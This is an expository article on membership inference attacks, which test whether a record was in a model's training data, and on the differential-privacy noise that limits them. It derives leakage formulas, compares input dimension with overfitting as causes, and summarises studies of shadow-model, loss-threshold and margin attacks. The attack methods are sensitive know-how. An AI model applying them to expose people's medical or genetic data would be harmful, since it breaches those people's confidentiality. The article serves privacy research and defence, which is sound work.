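# Why high-dimensional data exposes individual training records, and what protective noise costs in accuracy

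## What it means to identify a training record, and where noise can be added

A machine-learning model contains numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts until the model fits a set of examples, called training data. The fitted parameters keep traces of individual examples. Membership inference uses these traces to try to determine, from a model's outputs or parameters, whether a given record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, was in its training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can do this, and developers meet it by adding random noise somewhere between the raw data and the model's answers. The noise can reduce accuracy because it blurs useful patterns along with the traces. Researchers disagree about whether records that consist of many numbers, such as images, are easier to identify, and about whether hiding them takes so much noise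 that the model becomes useless.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a trainer and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give these rules:

1. The trainer draws a dataset at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The trainer flips a fair coin. On heads, the trainer picks a record from the training data (a member). On tails, the trainer draws a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
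3. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, and the ability to draw more samples from the population.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member" and wins if the answer matches the coin.

Members and non-members come from the same population because an attacker could otherwise win by recognizing the sort of record, without looking at the model. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that, under nearly identical rules, the attacker can learn nothing about the coin from the record alone, so any advantage must come from the model.

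Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) describes a black-box setting, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the model's outputs. In the white-box setting, the attacker can also see the model's parameters and intermediate computations.

Over many rounds, an attacker's true positive rate is the share of members the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker calls members. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. An attacker who is right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members has an advantage of 0.2.

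All of this measures one particular attacker, who may not be very good. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, remove that dependence by fixing a single record and asking what the best possible attacker could do. That attacker compares how probable the observed output is with and without the record in the data, and guesses whichever case makes the output more probable. The resulting advantage equals the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Leakage defined this way depends on the record and the training procedure, and any attack that someone runs gives a lower bound on it.

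### Why a few confident hits matter more than average accuracy

Carlini and colleagues compare two attackers with the same average accuracy, 50.05%, which is barely better than random guessing. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Only the first harms anyone, because it reliably identifies some users.

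The same thing happens with real attacks. A simple one by Yeom and colleagues calls a record a member when the model's loss on it (a measure of its error) is low. Carlini and colleagues ran this attack on an image classifier that was right on 92% of new images, and it was correct for 60% of an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. So the attack is fairly good at ruling records out but no use for identifying members.

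Their own attack calibrates a separate test for each record. The attacker trains many imitation models, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the first group's confidence on the record and another to the second group's, and checks which curve better matches the real model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this raised average accuracy only from 59.4% to 63.8%, but it raised the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 0% to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the true positive rate at the same false positive rate was 27.6%.

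When few of the candidates are in the training data, an attacker needs a low false positive rate to identify any of them with confidence. Suppose that a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients with one disease, and that an attacker holds files on a million people, including those patients. With a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, the attacker flags 600 patients and 399,600 other people, so a flagged person has about a 0.15% chance of being a patient. If the attacker instead achieved the rates that Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, 8.4% true positives and 0.1% false positives, the attack would flag 84 patients and 999 others. At their strictest setting, with 2.2% true positives and 0.001% false positives, it would miss 978 patients but flag 22, along with about 10 other people, so roughly two in three flagged people would be patients.

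### Why anyone should mind

Knowing that a record was in a training set often reveals little, but it becomes sensitive when records had to meet some condition to be included. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example: if a developer used only the records of people with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was among them reveals that the person has the disease. According to Hu and colleagues, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes a successful membership inference attack as a violation of confidentiality. Membership inference is also a component of stronger attacks that try to reconstruct a record's content.

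Shokri and colleagues do not count it as a leak when a model uncovers a real link between a visible trait and a genetic risk, even though anyone can then apply that link to a stranger. The link affects everyone in the population, including people whose data the developer never touched, and no training method can prevent this without preventing the model from learning. Membership inference isolates the extra risk that a person takes on by being in the data.

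An attacker must already hold a record to test whether it was in the training data. Someone who has a complete medical file therefore has little to gain from the test. The attack does more damage when the record lacks the sensitive fact, as a face or a genome usually does. Research on the subject began with genomes.

### From pooled DNA to machine learning

Geneticists who look for the causes of a disease compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the average frequency of each letter in the patient group can reveal individuals in that group. Geneticists had published these averages for years, assuming that averaging over many people hid the individuals.

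Their test needs a person's genotype, the group's averages and the averages of a reference population with similar ancestry. Call the person's value at one position Y (0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many copies of the letter the person carries), the group average M and the reference average R. The test computes |Y − R| − |Y − M|, which is positive when the person lies closer to the group than to the reference. Each member's data pulls the group average very slightly towards their own value, so for members this quantity tends to be a little above zero. The shift at a single position is worthless as evidence, but the sum over enough positions is decisive. In simulations, 25,000 positions were enough to detect a person who supplied less than 1% of the DNA, at a p-value under one in a million. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the test found every contributor without a false positive.

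*Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) recounts how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by closing public access to such averages. It also discusses follow-up work, which found that the test produced few false positives but could miss many members, and that a poorly matched reference population made it less reliable. The NIH reopened most of the data in 2018, but kept the option of tighter protection for studies of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) stated that the agency knew of no reported case of anyone matching a person to a study in this way, outside research meant to show that it could happen. The absence of reports is some evidence that the practical risk was low, though anyone who did this for gain would have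 been unlikely to announce it.

Shokri and colleagues studied the same question in machine learning, where the attacker has no published averages and sees only a model's answers. They introduced shadow models, whose training data the attacker knows, and used them to train a second model to distinguish answers on members from answers on non-members. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 shopping records, and 74% against models trained by Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas it was above 70%. These are average accuracies, so they have the weakness described above. When Carlini and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-10, it identified 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

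### Three things that people call "dimension"

In the DNA test, more positions meant more evidence. Whether longer records are easier to identify in general depends on which quantity grows. The input dimension d is how many numbers describe one record, the parameter count p is how many numbers make up the trained model, and n is the number of training records.

In the simplest release of all, the average of n records, d and p coincide, because the average has exactly as many numbers as a record. Azize and Basu analyse this case, with d and n growing in proportion. For a model that processes images, d and p can come apart completely:

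| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Parameters of a linear model with ten classes | 30,730 | 1,505,290 |
| Parameters of a convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3×3 | 1,792 | 1,792 |

A linear model has a separate weight for each input number and class, so p grows linearly with d. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a larger image adds positions but no filter weights. If the network averages over positions before its last layer, p does not change. If the last layer instead has weights for every position, only that layer grows.

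The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block of copies multiplies the input dimension by 49, along with the number of weights in a linear model, but adds no information. Genomes have a milder form of this redundancy, because people tend to inherit neighbouring positions together. This is probably part of the reason Homer and colleagues found that 50,000 positions separated members from non-members as well as all 504,605 did. The idea applies to gradients too. A record's gradient is the list of corrections it contributes during training, one for each of the p parameters, and these may vary along far fewer than p independent directions.

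### Differential privacy

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, trace the definition to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. In the form that machine-learning researchers mostly use, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

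$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs. The probabilities come from randomness inside M, which is why noise is unavoidable: a procedure with no randomness can meet the condition only by ignoring its data.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 1.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. δ allows a small exception to this limit. It must be far below 1/n, since a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the formula. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, note that Gaussian noise, the usual choice in machine learning, does not fail this way. They also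 stress that the developer must decide what one "record" is. If a patient contributes forty scans, a guarantee for each scan is much weaker than a guarantee for the patient.

In the membership game, if S is the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "member", the formula limits the true positive rate to at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Ignoring δ, at a false positive rate of 0.1% an attacker can catch at most 0.27% of members when ε = 1 and at most 5.5% when ε = 4. When ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker at that false positive rate.

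Advantage behaves similarly. Yeom and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed e^ε − 1, but this bound is uninformative once ε passes about 0.7, because advantage is never greater than 1. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal state the guarantee as two constraints on the attacker's false-positive and false-negative rates. Adding these constraints gives a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) when δ = 0, which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep-learning practitioners commonly accept values of ε up to 10. At such high values, the guarantee places almost no limit on membership advantage in theory, and experiments are needed to find out how close real attackers come to the limit.

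### Five places for the noise

How much noise a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the quantity that receives the noise. Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *DP-UTIL*, distinguish five points at which a developer can add it:

- **Inputs:** the developer adds noise to every training record before training starts.
- **Training objective:** the developer adds a random term to the function that training minimises, and then minimises it as usual.
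- **Gradients:** the developer adds noise to the corrections at every training step, as in the algorithm DP-SGD, which first limits how large any one record's correction can be.
- **Finished parameters:** the developer trains normally and adds noise to the final numbers before releasing them.
- **Predictions:** the developer leaves the model alone and adds noise to each answer it gives.

Processing a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee, so noise protects everything computed from that output. Noise added to the inputs protects every model trained on them, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues call this the hardest place to add noise without ruining the result. They rate predictions the easiest, provided that users can ask only a limited number of questions and the model stays on a server the developer controls, since anyone who obtains the parameters can bypass the noise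 entirely.

Adding noise to the objective or the finished parameters suits simple models such as logistic regression, where training has a single best solution and we can bound how far one record moves it. Deep networks have no such convenient bound, and Jarin and Eshete tested their deep networks only with noise in the inputs, gradients and predictions. Gradient noise is the most common choice for deep networks.

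Where noise is added also determines how many numbers it must cover. Input noise covers the d numbers in each record. Noise in the gradients or the trained parameters covers p numbers, and in a convolutional network p may not depend on the image size. Noise in the predictions of a ten-class model covers ten numbers per prediction.

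## The case that records with more dimensions are easier to identify

The argument that longer records are easier to identify extends the reasoning behind the DNA test of Homer and colleagues. A longer record gives an attacker more pieces of weak evidence to add up. The simplest case is again a published average of n records, where d and p are equal. Later work gives a formula for how well the best possible attacker can do against such an average.

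### How faint clues add up in an average

Suppose that each record consists of d independent coordinates, and that the attacker holds one record and knows the population's mean and variance for every coordinate. Take a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let z be the record's value there. If the record was not in the data, the published average differs from μ only by sampling error, which is typically about σ/√n. If the record was in the data, it also pulls the average towards itself by (z − μ)/n. Measured against the sampling error, the pull is

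$$\frac{(z-\mu)/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

For example, suppose n is 10,000 and each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The record moves the average in any one coordinate by 0.0001, while the sampling error is about 0.01, a hundred times larger. An attacker who used only that coordinate would have an advantage of 0.4%.

The best way to combine the coordinates is to check whether the published average leans the same way as the record. For each coordinate, the attacker multiplies the record's distance from the population mean by the published average's distance from it, divides by the variance, and adds up the results:

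$$T=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)(\hat\mu_j-\mu_j)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Here the hat marks the published average. How well T works depends on one number, the record's leakage score:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

T averages 0 if the record was not in the data and s if it was, because the record's pull on each coordinate adds a little to T in the same direction. The variance of T is about s in both cases. The attacker must therefore distinguish two bell curves whose centres are s apart and whose standard deviations are √s, so the gap between them is √s standard deviations. More dimensions help the attacker because the signal grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the random spread grows only in proportion to its square root, since random errors partly cancel.

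To maximise the advantage, the attacker answers "member" whenever T is above the midpoint, s/2. The true positive rate is then Φ(√s/2) and the false positive rate is Φ(−√s/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{advantage}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s}}{2}\right)-1$$

In *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, the published version of their paper on individual leakage, Azize and Basu (2025) prove that this formula is exact in the limit where d and n grow in proportion, and that no attack on the average can beat it. Their proof assumes independent coordinates without very heavy tails, but the data need not follow a bell curve. They also show that the best true positive rate at any fixed false positive rate f is Φ(Φ⁻¹(f) + √s).

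For a typical record, the squared distance from the mean is about equal to the variance in each coordinate. Each term in the sum is then about 1, and the leakage score is about d/n. Sankararaman and colleagues had found the same ratio for yes/no data in 2009, as Azize and Basu point out. In the ±1 example every record has a score of exactly d/n, so the formulas give these results for an average of 10,000 records:

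| Record | d | Leakage score | Best advantage | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 yes/no answers | 24 | 0.0024 | 2% | 0.12% |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 0.31 | 22% | 0.56% |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 15.1 | 95% | 79% |

The last column matters most to anyone worried about confident identification. By that measure the 32×32 image is still fairly safe, since the attacker catches only about one member in 180, even though the advantage is 22%. For the larger image, the attacker catches almost four members in five. To make the larger image as safe as the smaller one, the developer would have to average 490,000 records, 49 times as many.

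The formula also explains why the DNA attack is so strong. With 1,000 patients and 25,000 independent positions in the genome, the leakage score would be 25, and the best attacker's advantage would be about 99%.

The 95% comes from the setting that best suits the argument. It is not a prediction about image classifiers, because the pixels of a real photograph are not independent and a classifier is not an average of its training images. The rest of the case is an attempt to show that much of the argument holds in other settings.

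### Unusual records leak more

A typical record has a score of d/n, but a particular record's score depends on how far it lies from the population mean. Suppose one coordinate records a trait that 1% of people have. For someone with the trait, that coordinate contributes (0.99)²/(0.01 × 0.99) = 99 to the sum, as much as 99 typical coordinates. For someone without it, the contribution is about 0.01. Thirty such traits therefore add nearly 3,000 to a person's sum, which is about the total for a typical 32×32 image.

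Azize and Basu tested this on simulated yes/no data with n = 1,000 and d = 5,000. They built one record with the less common value in every coordinate and another with the more common value in every coordinate. The attack was much better at detecting whether the first record was in the dataset. Records with higher scores were also easier to attack in experiments on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing.

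Deleting the outliers does not solve this. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting the most exposed records leaves others exposed in their place, which they called the privacy onion effect. Azize and Basu explain this with the leakage score. Without the outliers the population has a smaller variance, so the same distance from the mean gives a higher score, and the scores of the remaining records rise. The average score is d/n for any population, so deleting records raises it slightly, because n falls.

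### The threshold when the average is noisy

Developers often publish averages that contain more error than sampling alone would produce, sometimes because they add noise on purpose. Let α be this extra error per coordinate, in units of the population's standard deviation. The record still pulls the average by the same amount, but the random error that hides the pull now has variance 1/n + α² instead of 1/n. Repeating the calculation for a typical record gives

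$$s=d\cdot\frac{1/n^2}{1/n+\alpha^2}=\frac{d}{n+n^2\alpha^2}$$

The denominator of this fraction is the threshold in the theoretical literature. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) state in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that an attacker who fully knows the population succeeds once d exceeds about n + n²α², and that no attacker succeeds when d is well below that. They credit the attack to a 2015 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who worked with yes/no data, and restate the result for data that follow a multivariate bell curve.

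In their definition, the attacker succeeds by flagging at least 51% of members and at most 49% of non-members, an advantage of only 2%. The advantage also grows gradually with d instead of jumping at the threshold. By the formula above, it is 2% when d is about one four-hundredth of n + n²α², and 38% when d equals n + n²α². The other half of their result is that the best attacker's advantage is at most the square root of d/(n + n²α²). For the record with 24 yes/no answers, this limit is 4.9% and the true advantage is 2%.

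With n = 10,000, the threshold for an exact average is 10,000 dimensions. Extra error equal to the sampling error (α = 0.01) only doubles the threshold to 20,000. At α = 0.1, the n²α² term dominates and the threshold is just over a million. That much noise would cut the best advantage against the 224×224 image from 95% to about 15%. It is ten times the sampling error, but only a tenth of the spread between individual records.

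High-dimensional averages can reveal the contents of training records as well as their membership. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that if the dimension is high enough, any sufficiently accurate estimator of a mean lets an attacker who designs the data distribution reconstruct a constant fraction of the training records.

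### Whether correlated pixels weaken the argument

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. If the average is published exactly, the 3,072 pixel values still provide 3,072 separate clues to an attacker who knows how the pixels are correlated.

Two neighbouring pixels give an attacker two full clues, however strongly they are correlated. If each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the two are nearly equal most of the time, but the attacker can use their difference as well as their sum. The difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so when n is 10,000, one photograph moves its average by about 0.000014. The sampling error of that average is smaller than usual by the same factor, at about 0.0014. The shift is therefore a hundredth of the sampling error, as it is for an independent coordinate, so the difference provides one full clue and the sum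 provides the other.

The same thing works for any number of pixels. A suitable rotation turns correlated coordinates into uncorrelated ones, some of which vary a lot and some very little. A direction in which the population varies little gives each record a small pull, but the sampling error in that direction shrinks by the same factor. In matrix notation, if x is the record, μ the vector of means and Σ the population's covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations), the leakage score is

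$$s=\frac{1}{n}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Its average over the population is d/n for every invertible covariance Σ. Haghifam and colleagues state both halves of their threshold for any such Σ, provided that any added noise has the same shape as the data.

This result depends on the attacker using the inverse of Σ. An attacker who ignores the correlations and multiplies the record by the published average mostly measures the directions in which photographs vary most, and these contain few independent clues. What matters for this attacker is the effective dimension, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the uncorrelated directions. For the two pixels this is 2²/(1.99² + 0.01²), or about 1.01. The objection therefore holds for this attacker, who gets about one clue from the pair instead of two.

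To make the correction, an attacker has to learn the correlations from other samples, possibly from many more records than the developer averaged. The average must also be exact, because noise of equal strength in every pixel hides the weak directions first. If both conditions are met, only the rank of the data, which is the number of directions in which they vary, limits the leakage. Enlarging 32×32 images by copying their pixels does not help the attacker, because the rank stays at 3,072 or less, which keeps the best advantage at 22% or less. Real high-resolution photographs have a far higher rank, partly because the camera's sensor adds slightly different noise to each pixel. That noise helps to identify the file, although it is useless for recognising what is in the picture.

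The attacker therefore needs a very good copy. An attacker with only a 32×32 thumbnail can shrink the published average to match, but the attack then uses only 3,072 dimensions and its advantage falls from 95% to 22%. Azize and Basu generalize this result. They show that when the attacker tests for a record similar to the true one, the separation between the two bell curves is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two records, after scaling for the population's variance. A copy that looks close may match badly by this measure, because the eye mostly notices the directions in which photographs vary a lot.

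### Models that are more than averages

Some of the same mathematics applies to models that capture how attributes depend on one another. *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models* (Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos, 2019) studies Bayesian networks, which store the probability of each attribute given the values of the attributes it depends on. It finds that the best attack follows the curve given above for averages, with a leakage score of p/n, where p is the number of independent parameters in the model. If the attributes do not depend on each other, p equals the number of yes/no attributes, and the result is the same as for averages.

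The number of parameters, p, exceeds the number of attributes, d, once the model includes dependencies. A network of 100 unconnected yes/no attributes has 100 parameters. If each attribute depends on three others, the network must store eight probabilities per attribute, nearly 800 in total. The records still have 100 attributes, but the leakage score is almost eight times as high. Murakonda and colleagues tested their formula on location check-ins, purchase histories and genomes, and the measured power of the best attack came very close to the formula's prediction. Their derivation assumes that the developer estimates every parameter from enough records for the bell-curve approximation to hold, and that no probability is close to 0 or 1.

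This supports part of the case by confirming that small traces add up in models other than averages. But the traces are in the released parameters, so records with more dimensions increase the leakage only when they add parameters, as they always do in an average.

It does so in linear regression too, where the model has one weight per input number. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, analyse an attacker who sees only the model's squared error on a record. They assume inputs that follow a bell curve, with any correlations. The scaled squared distance from before, now without the division by n, reappears as the record's leverage, h. Including the record in the training data multiplies the model's squared error on it by approximately

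$$\left(\frac{n-p}{n-p+h}\right)^2$$

A typical record has h equal to p. So with 10,000 training records and 24 inputs, training on a record lowers the error on it by about 0.5%, which is hard to detect. With 3,072 inputs, it lowers the error by 52%. During training, each of the 3,072 weights adjusts slightly to the record, and together these adjustments improve the prediction for it. The attacker looks only at the single resulting number, so this attack doesn't involve adding up clues coordinate by coordinate.

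The drop in squared error is roughly 2e²h/(n − p), where e is how far the record's true answer lies from the underlying trend. The most exposed records therefore have unusual inputs and answers that are hard to predict. A record with unusual inputs reveals little to this attacker if its answer fits the trend perfectly. The drop also shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows, as the score for averages does.

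The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea there. They compute each record's leverage from the features that a trained network passes to its last layer, and combine it with the record's error. This method requires only one trained model, and it picked out the records most exposed to strong attacks better than the error alone or the size of the record's gradient did. That is good evidence that distance from the rest of the data matters in deep networks, but weaker evidence that image size does. The method measures distance between features, and the number of features need not change when the images get larger.

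### Neural networks trained on nearly orthogonal records

In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) prove the most direct theorem about input dimension for neural networks. They study two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. Such a network outputs a single number, whose sign gives the class and whose size reflects the network's confidence.

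The theorem starts from what happens when training continues after the network already classifies every training record correctly. Earlier mathematical work showed that, with the usual loss functions, the network's weights then tend towards a particular kind of solution, roughly one that keeps the weights as small as possible while keeping every training record's output at or above some minimum size on the correct side. This minimum is called the margin, and records whose output is exactly the minimum lie on the margin. In such a solution, the network's weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the records on the margin, and the other training records contribute nothing.

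The output for any input is therefore a combination of the inner products between that input and the training records. The inner product of two records is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it is large when they point in similar directions. In high dimensions, two independent random records are almost orthogonal, meaning their inner product is small compared with that of either record with itself. With coordinates of ±1, a record's inner product with itself is d, while its inner product with another random record is typically around √d. These values are 24 and 5 for d = 24, 3,072 and 55 for d = 3,072, and 150,528 and 388 for d = 150,528.

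The inner products between training records are too small for the other records to bring any one record's output up to the margin. Each record therefore needs a positive weight of its own, and only records on the margin have one, so every training record ends up exactly on the margin. A new record from the same population also has small inner products with the training records, so its output is well below the margin. An attacker can submit a record and classify it as a training record if the size of the output reaches the margin. This needs no access to the network's weights and works however the training records are labelled, even at random.

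The attacker does need an idea of where the margin is. Smorodinsky and colleagues show that a small set of candidates is enough if the attacker knows that at least one is a member, because the largest output in the set is then almost certainly the margin.

The theorem requires the inner products between different records to be so small that n of them together are still much smaller than d, with high probability for the whole training set. Each is around √d, so n must be well below √d. For images with independent ±1 coordinates, that allows far fewer than 388 training records at 224×224 and far fewer than 55 at 32×32. The attack on averages, by contrast, works with n as large as d. The theorem also assumes that training has run to the limit described above, although Smorodinsky and colleagues show that small departures from that limit have little effect on the result.

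They also tested whether the effect appears at lower dimensions than the theorem requires. They drew 20 training points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on them, and varied the dimension d from 1 to 1,000. They compared the network's outputs for 5,000 fresh test points with the margin and averaged over 10 runs. At d = 20 about 80% of the test points fell below the margin, and at d = 100 nearly all did. The share of training points on the margin, allowing 10% slack, rose with d. The theorem would require d to be about the square of the number of training points, which is 400 here.

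A rough calculation explains why the effect appears at such a low dimension. The theorem covers the worst case, in which all the small inner products push a fresh point's output in the same direction. In practice their signs are random and they mostly cancel, so the output is around √(n/d) times the margin instead of n/√d times. By this estimate, members and non-members should begin to separate when d is about equal to n, as they do for averages. A fresh point's output would be about as large as the margin at d = 20 and a little under half of it at d = 100, which fits the experiment reasonably well.

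Smorodinsky and colleagues report similar behaviour in deeper networks and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In their main experiment, they give test accuracies of at least 85% throughout, but if the two clusters are the two classes, even the best possible classifier could get only 84% on clusters as close together as they describe. The clusters they used may have been further apart.

The result is hard to apply to photographs partly because the experiment changes the record length d and the parameter count p together. Each of the 10,000 neurons has a weight for every input number, so the network grows from about 30,000 parameters at d = 1 to about 10 million at d = 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of longer records from that of a larger model.

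The other obstacle is correlation between pixels. An attacker with an exact average can correct for it, but one who sees only a network's output cannot, because the network has already combined the raw inner products into one number. Whether two photographs are nearly orthogonal then depends on the effective dimension, which for the two neighbouring pixels was 1.01 instead of 2. A larger photograph of the same scene adds many pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, so two large photographs may be hardly closer to orthogonal than two small ones.

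## The case that overfitting and scarce data, not input size, expose records

Smorodinsky and colleagues trained their network on only 20 points, so its behaviour may have had more to do with the shortage of data than with the length of the records. Many researchers favour this explanation. They think a model exposes its training records when it overfits, meaning that it fits those records better than new ones from the same population. On this view, longer records matter only if they make a model overfit, and large images pose little risk when a developer has plenty of examples.

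### How a gap in accuracy becomes an attack

Yeom and colleagues prove the link with a very simple attack. The attacker knows a record and its correct label, asks the model to classify the record, and answers "member" if the model gets it right. The true positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false positive rate is its accuracy on new data. So

$$\text{advantage}=\text{training accuracy}-\text{accuracy on new data}$$

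which is the generalisation gap. If a classifier is right on every training image and on 60% of new ones, the attacker's advantage is 40%, and the attack takes one query and no shadow models. The theorem also covers other measures of loss. If the loss never exceeds some value B, an attacker who answers "non-member" with probability loss/B has an advantage equal to the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by B.

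The best attacker does at least as well as this one, so a large gap guarantees leakage. Leakage is still possible when the gap is small, because a better attack may exist.

Input size can affect the gap even though it does not appear in the formula, as in the earlier example of linear regression with 10,000 records. For models that predict a number, Yeom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and they calculate the advantage from the ratio of the typical error on new records to that on training records. With 24 inputs, the regression's ratio is 1.002 and the advantage is 0.1%. With 3,072 inputs, the ratio is 1.44 and the advantage is 18%. The extra weights cause this overfitting, and a convolutional network does not necessarily gain weights when its images get larger.

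Recent experiments can be used to check the gap formula on neural networks. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained networks on shopping records and on CIFAR-10 with several methods for reducing overfitting. A weight penalty discourages large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and label smoothing sets a softer target, such as 90% confidence in the right class instead of 100%. The table gives the generalisation gap in percentage points and the advantage of an attacker who sees the model's outputs.

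| Training method | Gap, shopping records | Advantage, shopping records | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Advantage, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2 | 13.9% | 12.1 | 22.1% |
| Mild weight penalty | 5.6 | 7.3% | 8.5 | 19.1% |
| Mild penalty, 25% dropout | 2.9 | 3.7% | 8.1 | 15.4% |
| Mild penalty, 50% dropout | 2.1 | 2.5% | 7.1 | 7.5% |
| Strong weight penalty | 1.6 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| Label smoothing | 10.6 | 16.4% | 13.5 | 37.0% |

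The advantage is above the gap in every row, and on the shopping records the two fall almost together, which supports the overfitting explanation. The mild penalty even raised accuracy on new records. The strong penalty closed the gap completely but cut accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 88% to 60%.

Label smoothing is an exception. On CIFAR-10 it widened the gap by only 1.5 points but raised the attacker's advantage from 22% to 37%. Accuracy measures only whether the model's answers are right, while the attacker also sees how confident the model is. Khalil and colleagues suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's confidence on its training records.

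### More classes, fewer examples of each

Early evidence that scarce data matters came from Shokri and colleagues, who trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They measured the attack by its precision, the share of records flagged as training members that really are members. Guessing on an even mix of members and non-members gives 50%. The median precision was 78% with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, or 250 per class, and 98% with about 200 images per class from CIFAR-100. Images in the two datasets are the same size, so input size cannot explain the difference. The CIFAR-100 networks overfitted far more, and even the one with the most training data classified only 20% of new images correctly.

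The simple loss attack of Yeom and colleagues later showed the same order, with a precision of 69% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

In another experiment, Shokri and colleagues kept the records fixed and changed only the number of classes. Each record listed which of 600 products a customer had bought. They sorted the customers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 shopping styles and each time had Google's commercial service train a classifier on 10,000 records. The last column shows the precision that Yeom's formula implies for an attacker who only checks whether the model's answer is right.

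| Classes | Average records per class | Gap (points) | Precision of the attack | Precision from the gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.5 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 500 | 21.9 | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| 50 | 200 | 30.7 | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 34.0 | 93.5% | 60.3% |

With up to 20 classes, the attack does hardly better than checking whether the model's answer is correct, but with 50 or more it does much better. Shokri and colleagues explain that a model with more classes gives the attacker more confidence values and must learn more detail about its training records to tell the classes apart. The experiment can't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of fewer records per class, because the two change together.

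Their hospital records had 6,170 yes/no attributes, about ten times as many as the shopping records. Google's service again trained a 100-class model on 10,000 records, but the attack's precision was only 66%. The hospital model was right on 67% of its training records and 52% of new ones, so it had not fitted its own data very closely. The two datasets differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that long records alone are not enough to cause severe leakage.

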